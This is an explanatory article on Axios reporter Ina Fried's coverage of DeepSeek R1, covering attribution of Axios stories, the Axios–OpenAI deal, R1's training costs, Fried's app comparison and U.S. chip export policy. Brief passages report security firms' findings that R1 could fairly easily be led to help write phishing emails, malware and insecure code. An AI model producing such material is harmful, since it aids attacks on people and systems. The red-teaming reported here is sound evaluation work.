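# Ina Fried's coverage of DeepSeek, Chinese AI and the U.S.–China race

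## Ina Fried, Axios AI+ and the release of DeepSeek R1

Ina Fried is the chief technology correspondent of Axios, an American news company that publishes much of its reporting as short e-mail newsletters. Fried co-writes Axios AI+, its daily newsletter on artificial intelligence. In late January 2025, the newsletter focused on DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that had just released a model called R1. R1 performed about as well as o1, a model from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and DeepSeek said it had spent far less. American technology shares fell sharply. The release also intensified debates already under way in Washington over whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China and whether a race with China is a reason to regulate AI companies lightly at home. Axios was still covering China's AI and the chip dispute in late 2026.

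### Fried's career and the newsletter

Fried covered other technology beats before AI. She started at two Orange County newspapers and Bridge News, a financial newswire where she covered chips, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ina Turpen Fried*. She then spent a decade at the technology news site CNET, where her subjects included Microsoft and Apple, starting in May 2000 (HBO Max's *Ina Fried*, a page for the television series that Axios made). She next covered mobile technology for All Things Digital and became a senior editor at its successor, Recode, where she also produced a series of conferences. At Axios she first wrote a general technology newsletter, Login. According to the podcast Masters of Scale, she has reported on technology for nearly 30 years and hosts Axios's AI+ Summit events. Roush (2026) reported in *Mills to cover AI for Axios* that Madison Mills joined her as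 co-author of AI+ in February 2026.

An issue of AI+ has between 1,000 and 1,300 words, with the word count and reading time listed at the top. The lead item always has the heading "1 big thing". Shorter items follow, then a few links under "Training data" and something light to finish, such as a new Lego set. Within each item, labels introduce the event ("Driving the news"), its importance ("Why it matters"), an objection ("Yes, but" or "Reality check"), a verdict ("The bottom line") and opinion ("Our thought bubble").

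The other labels separate fact from opinion less well than they seem to. Axios' *Stunning breakthroughs from China's DeepSeek AI alarm U.S. rivals* (2025), the company's main story on R1, suggests under "Why it matters" that withholding technology from China may have sped up Chinese progress, which is a disputed causal claim. Further down, the story concedes that no one knows where DeepSeek would stand without the restrictions, and the "thought bubble" then suggests that the U.S. might need to rethink its strategy. A hurried reader gets the opinion as part of the news and misses the concession. The Axios AI+ issue of January 28, 2025 went further and used "Why it matters" to express the hope that society might get what it wants from AI without spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure.

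### Whose words are whose

Each issue opens with a first-person greeting, often by a different writer from the items below it. The Axios AI+ issue of January 17, 2025 begins with a hunt for free soda refills in Munich, followed by a long item about cheap Chinese models. A shorter Axios version of the story, also from January 2025, credits the reporting to Scott Rosenberg and Alison Snyder. More recent issues print a byline on the lead item, which shows who wrote it. Fried and Mills share the masthead of *AI's rebellion phase* (2026), but Mills wrote the greeting and Maria Curi wrote the lead. Six days later, in Fried and Mills's *Longevity meets AI* (2026), Fried wrote the greeting ("Ina here") and Mills wrote the lead.

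A claim can therefore be safely attributed to Fried only if a byline, first-person writing in the item or a named interview shows that it is Fried's. Interviews need a little more care. In Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane*, an account of a March 2025 conversation at an Axios conference, Fried asks the questions and Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, answers them. The text refers to Fried in the third person throughout, so a colleague may have written it.

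By this test, Fried did not write the best-known DeepSeek stories. Rosenberg, who also edited AI+, wrote the main one; Axios' morning newsletter of January 27, 2025 and Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) both credit him with its central argument. The morning newsletter credits Ben Berkowitz with the story on the market panic. Dan Primack seems to have written Axios' *DeepSeek resets the board* (2025), on the danger to venture capital firms, since Axios' afternoon newsletter of the same day credits him. The items in AI+ on January 28 carry no byline, so they can be attributed only to Axios. That leaves three pieces by Fried: a first-person test of DeepSeek against ChatGPT, the Lehane interview, and a report of March 17, 2026, listed on her author page, Axios' *Ina Fried*, that Nvidia was restarting production of its H200 chips for sale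 in China.

The Nvidia report is the latest China story that can be firmly attributed to Fried. She was still co-writing AI+ in October 2026 and may have written shorter items on the subject since, but other people wrote Axios' larger China pieces that autumn. Jim VandeHei, the company's chief executive, wrote about Chinese strategy (VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*), and two Washington reporters wrote a November report on stalled chip restrictions (Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*).

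### DeepSeek, from V3 to the market fall

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It grew out of a hedge-fund firm in 2023 and hired young scientists to do basic research into more efficient models, with little attention to consumer products. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

Those bans are export controls, government rules that forbid companies from selling certain goods to certain countries or require a license for each sale. Since 2022 the U.S. has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. These chips provide most of the compute, or processing power, used to train and run a model. Most of them come from the American company Nvidia, which also sold China a weaker version, the H800, until the U.S. barred that too in 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, according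 to Axios' *China's AI keeps getting better — and cheaper* (2025), the full version of the Rosenberg and Snyder story.

V3, released in late December 2024, is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to generate new text. On standard tests it scored close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most advanced models then publicly available from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. DeepSeek put the training cost at roughly $5.6 million. Specialists noticed V3, as did Rosenberg and Snyder, whose story appeared three days before R1 was released.

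On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts on its answer at once, a reasoning model first works through the problem at length, trying one approach and dropping it for another. This takes more computation for every question and helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, a few months earlier. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developers' software strengthens the behavior that leads to good results.

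R1 was also an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI did not release o1's weights. DeepSeek published R1's under the MIT license, as CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* notes, and that license lets anyone use, alter and resell them. Axios usually calls this "open source", though strictly the term requires more than published weights, including what an outsider would need to rebuild the model from scratch.

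In the Axios AI+ issue of January 31, 2025, Fried put the same questions to DeepSeek's own app, which sends its data to China, to ChatGPT, and to a version of R1 run by the American search company Perplexity, which could host the model itself because its weights were open. Asked what happened in China on June 4, 1989, DeepSeek's app declined to answer, while the other two described the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square. On harmless subjects, the three gave similar answers. All of them suggested workable dinners for a household with clashing diets, and when Fried asked them to imagine a city in the year 2100, DeepSeek's app and Perplexity gave nearly identical descriptions and both named the city EcoNova. She concluded that DeepSeek had no significant edge for the average user, and that Americans who wanted to try it had better options than the app.

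Fried's test is thin evidence about quality, because it took a day and a handful of prompts and left out specialized coding and mathematics, where a reasoning model ought to stand out. It is better evidence about who controls the answers. If R1 refuses a question on one service and answers it on another, at least some of the censorship must lie in the service around the model. However, Perplexity may have adjusted its copy, and a single political question cannot show how much censorship DeepSeek had trained into the weights. The stand-alone version, Axios' *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (2025), adds that the breakthrough was seemingly comparable performance at a much lower training cost.

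An unsigned item in the same issue reported that researchers at the security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with chat histories and secret keys among more than a million lines of logs. A business that ran R1 on its own machines would have avoided that risk. But Palo Alto Networks found that users could fairly easily get R1 to help with phishing emails and malware, and that kind of weakness remains wherever the model runs because it is in the weights.

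By January 26 DeepSeek's app led the free iPhone charts in both China and the U.S., according to Semafor's *Chinese AI model shakes Big Tech* (2025). On Monday, January 27, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, which the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* calls the largest one-day loss by any company in history. Investors had begun to doubt that AI would need so many expensive chips. But Apple, which is more a buyer of AI than a seller, gained over $100 billion. The same day, DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing attacks on its services, and President Trump called its progress a "wake-up call" for American industry.

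Two days later, OpenAI told Axios that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately" used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a technique known as distillation (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). Axios already had a business agreement with OpenAI at the time.

### The agreement between Axios and OpenAI

Axios and OpenAI had announced their three-year deal on January 15, five days before R1's release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to fund four new Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) that OpenAI would pay for newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT would use Axios journalism in its answers, with attribution and links, and Axios could build products on OpenAI's technology. The arrangement has grown since. *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* investigation, counts thirteen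 newsletters backed by OpenAI and reports that OpenAI may also train its models on Axios' free stories.

Axios prints a disclosure under some articles. It mentions a "licensing and technology agreement", access to part of the story archives, help with local launches in four cities, and some AI tools, and it ends with "Axios has editorial independence." The version in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (July 2026) is much the same but refers to "several" cities instead of four. The disclosure does not mention training.

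The sentence on independence is Axios' own assurance. VandeHei told CJR that the contract is "silent" on independence because both sides took it for granted. The companies will not disclose the sum or whether the deal stops Axios from suing OpenAI, so an outsider cannot tell how much Axios could lose by annoying its partner. The agreement does establish a motive, since OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, had asked Washington to protect American AI companies, and was partly funding Axios' expansion.

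The articles themselves show little sign that the motive shaped the China coverage. In a story on R1, Rosenberg warned that OpenAI's turn toward consumer products could leave the U.S. in second place. The report on the distillation complaint noted that news publishers were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. When Fried pressed Lehane on whether OpenAI trained on copyrighted material, he went back to the race with China. CJR also points to sustained coverage of ChatGPT's alleged role in teen suicides. However, published articles can't show which stories editors chose not to pursue. One Axios employee told CJR anonymously that the lack of transparency had contributed to unease among reporters.

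The Lehane interview is where the deal comes closest to Fried's own work. According to VandeHei, Lehane was the OpenAI executive won over by the proposal for local newsrooms. Two months after the deal was announced, Lehane told Fried on an Axios stage that copyright should not hold American AI companies back against China. The write-up includes the disclosure but does not mention Lehane's part in the deal. CJR describes VandeHei and the chief operating officer, Allison Murphy, as the people behind the deal at Axios, and does not describe Fried as having a role.

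Companies other than OpenAI also have financial ties to Axios, which sells sponsorship of its live events. Fried was moderating some of these events at the World Economic Forum in Davos in the week of R1's release. Two Abu Dhabi investment companies, Mubadala and MGX, sponsored her conversation with the head of the software company SAP, according to Axios' *Monday's technology stories* (2025).

VandeHei responds to worries about bias by saying that readers can decide for themselves whether Axios favors OpenAI or any other sponsor. Readers need to know about the money to do that, but CJR found that Axios does not mention the deal in most of its OpenAI coverage unless a story concerns media deals. The report on OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek, published two weeks after the agreement, has no disclosure in its text.

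## What DeepSeek's success was taken to show

Between January 17 and January 31, 2025, Axios AI+ writers suggested several interpretations of DeepSeek's rise: powerful AI might no longer need vast spending, the U.S. lead over China was short, companies buying AI would gain what its sellers lost, and a Chinese app put Americans' data at risk. A reader could accept some of these and reject others. A bank, for instance, might believe that DeepSeek had trained a good model cheaply and still forbid its staff to use the app. The claims about money relied heavily on one figure, the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek said it cost to train V3.

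### The argument against scale

On January 28 the newsletter led with an item headed "size isn't everything". In it, Axios attacked the belief, held by American AI companies since the release of ChatGPT, that AI would keep improving as long as they gave it more chips, data, money and power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that AI gets "predictably better with scale", and Microsoft, Google and Amazon were building data centers on that assumption. Over the previous year, however, gains from size had become harder to find. One of the biggest recent advances, o1, came from letting a model work longer on each question. DeepSeek had now produced a comparable model on what it said was a fraction of OpenAI's budget. The item concluded more cautiously that everyone would still need Nvidia's chips and more data centers, though fewer than investors had assumed.

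DeepSeek's test results support the claim that R1 was comparable to o1, at least in some subjects. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for high school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. The two models were also nearly level in programming contests, but R1 correctly answered 30% of short factual questions, compared with 47% for o1. DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

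Reasoning models are weak evidence that AI companies don't need scale, though, because a company that saves money on training them may spend more on answering questions. With enough users, its total spending can go up.

### What the $5.6 million covers

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, meant it as praise when he called V3's cost "a joke of a budget", which Axios quoted on January 17. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Karpathy wrote that models this capable were supposed to need clusters of about 16,000 chips, and that DeepSeek had used 2,048.

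DeepSeek's researchers show the arithmetic in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). They count GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours. That makes 2.664 million hours for the main stage of training. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. The researchers then multiplied the total by $2, their assumed price for renting an H800 for an hour:

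2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The dollar figure is therefore an estimate of what the final training run would cost at a certain rental price. The researchers said plainly that it left out earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of training an earlier model in the R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. The 5,000 hours of final tuning cannot include that model's training, since R1 itself later took far longer.

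The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training costs to a model of V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price for computing. The dollar figure could therefore nearly halve or double depending on the assumed price, even if DeepSeek did nothing differently.

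This figure is hard to compare with an American lab's budget. Axios compared the $5.6 million with reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to "build and train" their current models. "Build" might cover research, staff and failed experiments, which DeepSeek had excluded. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a similar figure for models of that generation. But *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, from the analyst firm Creative Strategies, points out that neither explained what he was counting.

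A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, because Meta also published its GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million, or about eleven times as much as V3. The saving is impressive, but much smaller than the comparison with "hundreds of millions" suggests.

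Much of the saving probably came from V3's design, known as a mixture of experts. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about eleven times as many. The close match between this ratio and the saving is partly luck, because the companies also used different chips and methods. DeepSeek had published the design, so its American competitors could use it too.

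R1's own training cost came out only in September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the model's peer-reviewed description, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature*. They reported in the supplement that training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Most of this went into R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason purely by trial and error.

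| Training step | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: reinforcement learning | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The summary at the top of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000. But the article explains that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, the base model R1 was built on. Together, the final training runs for the two models cost about $5.9 million, again excluding the research behind them. That total also excludes the experiments in which DeepSeek's researchers first tried their methods on a smaller model.

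If DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, as OpenAI suspected, OpenAI would have borne part of the real cost. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they conceded that V3's training data, taken from the web, would have contained some AI-written text. DeepSeek has not published that data. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told *Scientific American* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. But other labs had since tried DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without them.

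### Nvidia's loss and Apple's gain

DeepSeek had published its calculation of V3's training cost, and stated what the figure excluded, a month before the market fell on January 27. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value that day, more than Home Depot and Lowe's were worth together, the Milwaukee Independent reported. Technology stocks in the S&P 500 fell 5.6%, their worst day since September 2020. That morning, Ben Berkowitz described for Axios the fear that the boom in AI spending "might have been for nothing".

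But not every company's shares fell, and Apple's rose by more than 3%. To Axios, the contrast suggested that whatever hurts companies that sell AI probably helps those that buy it, and that there are many more buyers. The argument is sensible, because if a free model does most of what an expensive one does, every company that uses AI can cut its costs or bargain for a lower price.

Nvidia is an odd example of a seller, however. It mainly sells chips to the companies that make and run AI, and those companies may well buy more if cheaper models attract more users. The January loss was a very poor measure of what DeepSeek had cost Nvidia. Its shares regained almost 9% the next day, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

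The benefit to buyers has lasted better. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, launched the model in October 2026 at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Opus scored 58. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi, so buyers could get that price without choosing a Chinese model.

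### Spending since January 2025

American technology companies did not cut back on AI spending. Axios noted that within days of the market fall, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said heavy spending on AI infrastructure would continue and called it a "strategic advantage". In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into data centers and other long-term assets, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals their planned spending for the whole year at between $720 billion and $740 billion, nearly three times what they spent two years before (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

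"Size isn't everything" therefore failed as a forecast. That does not make the argument behind it wrong, since companies can spend more than they need to. In October 2026, investors' fears that companies were overspending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

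Moonshot's experience suggests that at least some of the demand for computing is real. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, an earlier model, in July 2026. DeepSeek had shown that a lab could train a strong model for much less than people thought, but the $5.6 million does not include the expense of serving that model to everyone who wants it.

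### How far ahead the U.S. was

At Davos, the week before the market fell, people had generally agreed that the U.S. had a giant lead in AI. Axios recalled that the main question was whether there were enough building contractors for all the data centers. Axios had already described the lead as short in a January 17 newsletter item, although it noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger models on the way. In the same item, it credited U.S. chip restrictions with helping to preserve the lead and, more controversially, with pushing Chinese labs to become more efficient.

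Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher and author, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a major open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's preview of o1, which was released on September 12, 2024. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

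By this measure, the gap at release has halved since R1, but it grows again until the next open-weight model arrives. By December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, but only 52 days when it began selling access to the model twelve days earlier. Raschka notes that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the gap longer.

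Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. In that comparison, the gap was smallest around R1's release and then widened.

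China may therefore have been doing unusually well in January 2025, which would make that month a poor basis for predicting that it would soon overtake the U.S. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that when K3 appeared, analysts again expected the gap to narrow within "weeks". The gap has stayed at a few months on most measures. The January 17 description of a short U.S. lead has proved more accurate than either the confidence at Davos or the panic that followed.

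These figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. That is not quite the same as comparing China with the U.S. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on Raschka's measure. Among open-weight models, China was about three months ahead of the U.S.

### Fried's test of the DeepSeek app

Fried compared DeepSeek's app with ChatGPT and with R1 on Perplexity, focusing on what an ordinary user would notice. The app declined to answer her question about June 4, 1989, adding only that it was designed to give "helpful and harmless responses", with no hint that the subject was politically sensitive in China. R1 on Perplexity called the event a massacre and estimated that the army had deployed 300,000 troops.

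In the longer version of the test on the Axios website, Fried also asked where COVID-19 came from, another delicate subject for the Chinese government. DeepSeek's app answered, and like the other two services it discussed both the animal-market and laboratory theories. The newsletter left this question out and showed only the refusal, so its readers could easily have concluded that the app avoided every question that might embarrass Beijing.

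For the dinner question, Fried described her household. Her partner eats few carbohydrates, she avoids fat, red meat, pork and avocado, and their child likes pizza, chicken nuggets and burritos. DeepSeek's app suggested chicken bowls, a taco night and fajitas. Fried preferred the ideas from R1 on Perplexity, which included chicken pizza wraps. ChatGPT suggested coating each person's nuggets in a different crust, which she thought would take longer.

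DeepSeek generated the prompt about a city in 2100 after Fried asked for one that would show off its abilities. This may have given R1 an advantage, but ChatGPT, running o1, did about as well. DeepSeek's app described free health care and wind turbines built into skyscrapers, while ChatGPT described homes that residents could rearrange as their families grew.

R1 described nearly the same city in the app and on Perplexity, so the two services were probably running much the same model, and the difference in their responses about Tiananmen came from what each company had added or changed. But some of the censorship was probably also in the model's weights. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had trained further to remove Chinese political censorship. It would have had little reason to do this if all the censorship had been in the app.

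Fried's test left out mathematics, where R1 was far ahead of ordinary chatbots. On the 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, V3 39.2% and R1 79.8%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Comparing three dinner plans could not reveal that difference. Chatbots' answers to the same prompt also vary between attempts. DeepSeek's researchers had R1 answer each competition problem 64 times and averaged the results, whereas Fried reported one answer from each service. Her test was enough to show that a casual user had little reason to switch, but not whether R1 had caught up with o1.

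### The risk to users' data

American companies had begun to worry about their data before Fried published her test. Itamar Golan, chief executive of Prompt Security, told Axios that customers, many of them in the Fortune 500, were asking how to keep confidential information away from DeepSeek. People tell chatbots what they like and what they plan, and according to its privacy policy, DeepSeek processed their messages on servers in China, where the law could force the company to hand them over. Banning the app at work would not solve the problem, since employees had ignored similar bans on ChatGPT.

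The best reply was that R1's weights were open. Levi Gundert of the security company Recorded Future explained in the same item that a large company could run the model on its own computers and send nothing to China. Chinese hackers had also broken into the U.S. Treasury and several large telephone companies in the previous year, so they had little need for a chatbot to get American data.

The DeepSeek database that Wiz discovered that week exposed users to a more ordinary danger. Wiz checked about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses for unusual openings and within minutes reached the database, which required no password. It held logs going back to January 6, including users' chats in plain text, and would have let an intruder take full control. DeepSeek closed the hole promptly once Wiz reported it. Although the distinction may not have mattered much to users whose chats were in the logs,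 this was carelessness by a young company with a suddenly popular product and is no evidence of spying by the Chinese government.

Axios reported that the security company Enkrypt AI examined the R1 model and found it four times more likely than o1 to write malware and other insecure code. But DeepSeek's own researchers, Guo and colleagues, rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said it improved considerably when they added a separate risk control system. A company that downloads only the weights has to provide such a system itself.

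## Whether the U.S. should sell AI chips to China

Between DeepSeek's rise and the end of 2026, the U.S. government tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China, relaxed them and tightened them again.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first limits date from October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department also barred the H800 and extended its controls on chipmaking machinery beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under U.S. arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

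President Biden's last round of chip export controls took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. Chinese companies had been getting chips through other countries, and the new AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system. It also controlled the weights of closed AI models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule.

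Gregory Allen, who directs an AI center at the Washington think tank CSIS, told Axios that the chip controls were a "break in case of emergency" policy. As he understood it, the administration saw an emergency because it thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only a few years away. AGI is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Holding China back by even a year could matter a great deal if AGI is that close. But if it is decades away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it another reason to.

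The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Its policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April it had blocked the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. The chip's fast memory makes it useful for running models at scale. In July the administration allowed the H20 again, and it then planned to take 15% of the revenue from chips that Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD sold to China. In December it approved the much stronger H200. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, described these reversals to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

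The H200 approval came with conditions. From January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department reviewed each application individually instead of presuming it would refuse. Sellers had to certify that American buyers had enough chips, have the chips tested in the U.S. and check who would use them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The government's share also rose to 25%, which it collected as a tariff. Because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, Nvidia had to bring the chips into the U.S. and pay the tariff before sending them on to China.

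Dropping Biden's rule may have opened a loophole. Feith told the senators that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia and Singapore had apparently been buying servers full of Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that President Trump had repeatedly said China could not have. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), told exporters they needed a license to supply any subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever it was located. BIS maintained that this requirement was older than Biden's rule and had never lapsed.

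Chinese labs could still rent chips abroad. A lab in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data center without importing any. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 counts for a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The same rule requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repeals most of Biden's rule.

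### Amodei's case for withholding chips

At an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said chips might be the "only advantage we have" over China (Axios' *Chips may be "only advantage we have" over China, Amodei says* (2025)). He added that selling them to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. At Davos four months later, after the U.S. had approved H200 sales to China, he called the sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)).

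The nuclear comparison fits poorly. A country that buys its first nuclear weapon gains a new capability, whereas China already had strong AI models and made its own AI chips, but too few of the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

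Feith makes the fullest case against selling the chips. China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, so compute is where the U.S. and its allies have the clearest advantage. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip company. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 production would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.9 million for the U.S. On these figures, large sales of even an older American chip would give China computing power it cannot produce itself.

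Amodei has a commercial interest in the limits. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot and needs huge numbers of chips, and any chip sold to China is one an American lab cannot buy. Feith, who has no model to sell, reached the same conclusion, though he was urging the senators to pass a package of export bills at the time.

### The case for selling some chips

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, partly disagreed with Amodei at the Axios conference. She said the government was right to restrict AMD's most advanced chips, but she also wanted American technology to be the basis of the "AI stack" (the chips, models and applications that people use together) in as many countries as possible. Her dispute with Amodei was therefore about how advanced a chip has to be before the U.S. should withhold it. AMD stood to profit from a higher threshold, since the 15% arrangement covered its chips as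 well as Nvidia's.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former technology executive and investor, defended chip sales on strategic grounds in a conversation with Dan Primack of Axios. He said that when a Chinese company buys from Nvidia, Huawei loses the revenue and has less to spend on better chips. Krishnan was defending the policy of his own administration, which measured success by market share. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* found the policy inconsistent because if money helps Chinese chip companies develop faster, it must help American ones too, and the government was taking 15% of theirs.

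Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, defended chip sales to China on patriotic grounds. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had more to gain from sales than anyone else in the debate and had lobbied for them for months.

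Krishnan's argument depends on Huawei having chips left to sell. If Chinese companies already buy everything Huawei can make, Nvidia's sales take little revenue away from it. The best evidence in Krishnan's favor is that Beijing told China's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips shortly before the Axios conference, which suggests that it saw the chips as a threat to domestic producers. But that order also limits what the policy can do, because Nvidia can't win customers from Huawei if Beijing won't let them buy its chips.

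Feith rejected the related claim that controls cause China to build its own industry. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions, and its drive for self-reliance in chips began before the current controls.

### Fried's H200 report and what Nvidia shipped

On March 17, 2026, Huang told reporters, including Fried, at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose that the company had licenses for "many customers in China", had received purchase orders and was restarting production of the H200. Nvidia had reportedly halted production for China only weeks before. Fried's Axios report, *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*, also explained why the chips might never arrive. In late February, Nvidia had said that Washington had approved only small amounts and that the company did not know whether China would let them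 in.

At the same briefing, Axios asked Huang whether there were places AI should not go. He replied that there were many more places it needed to go, such as defense against cyberattacks. He also complained about people in technology "scaring everybody about a science fiction version of AI". Fried noted that his remarks came after Anthropic had refused to let the government use its AI for fully autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, so Huang and Amodei disagreed about more than chips.

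Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) confirms Huang's account and adds that Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s to China under the December approval. None had arrived by April either, according to Feith. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more Chinese companies had licenses but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent in August. Washington had allowed each company to buy up to about 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

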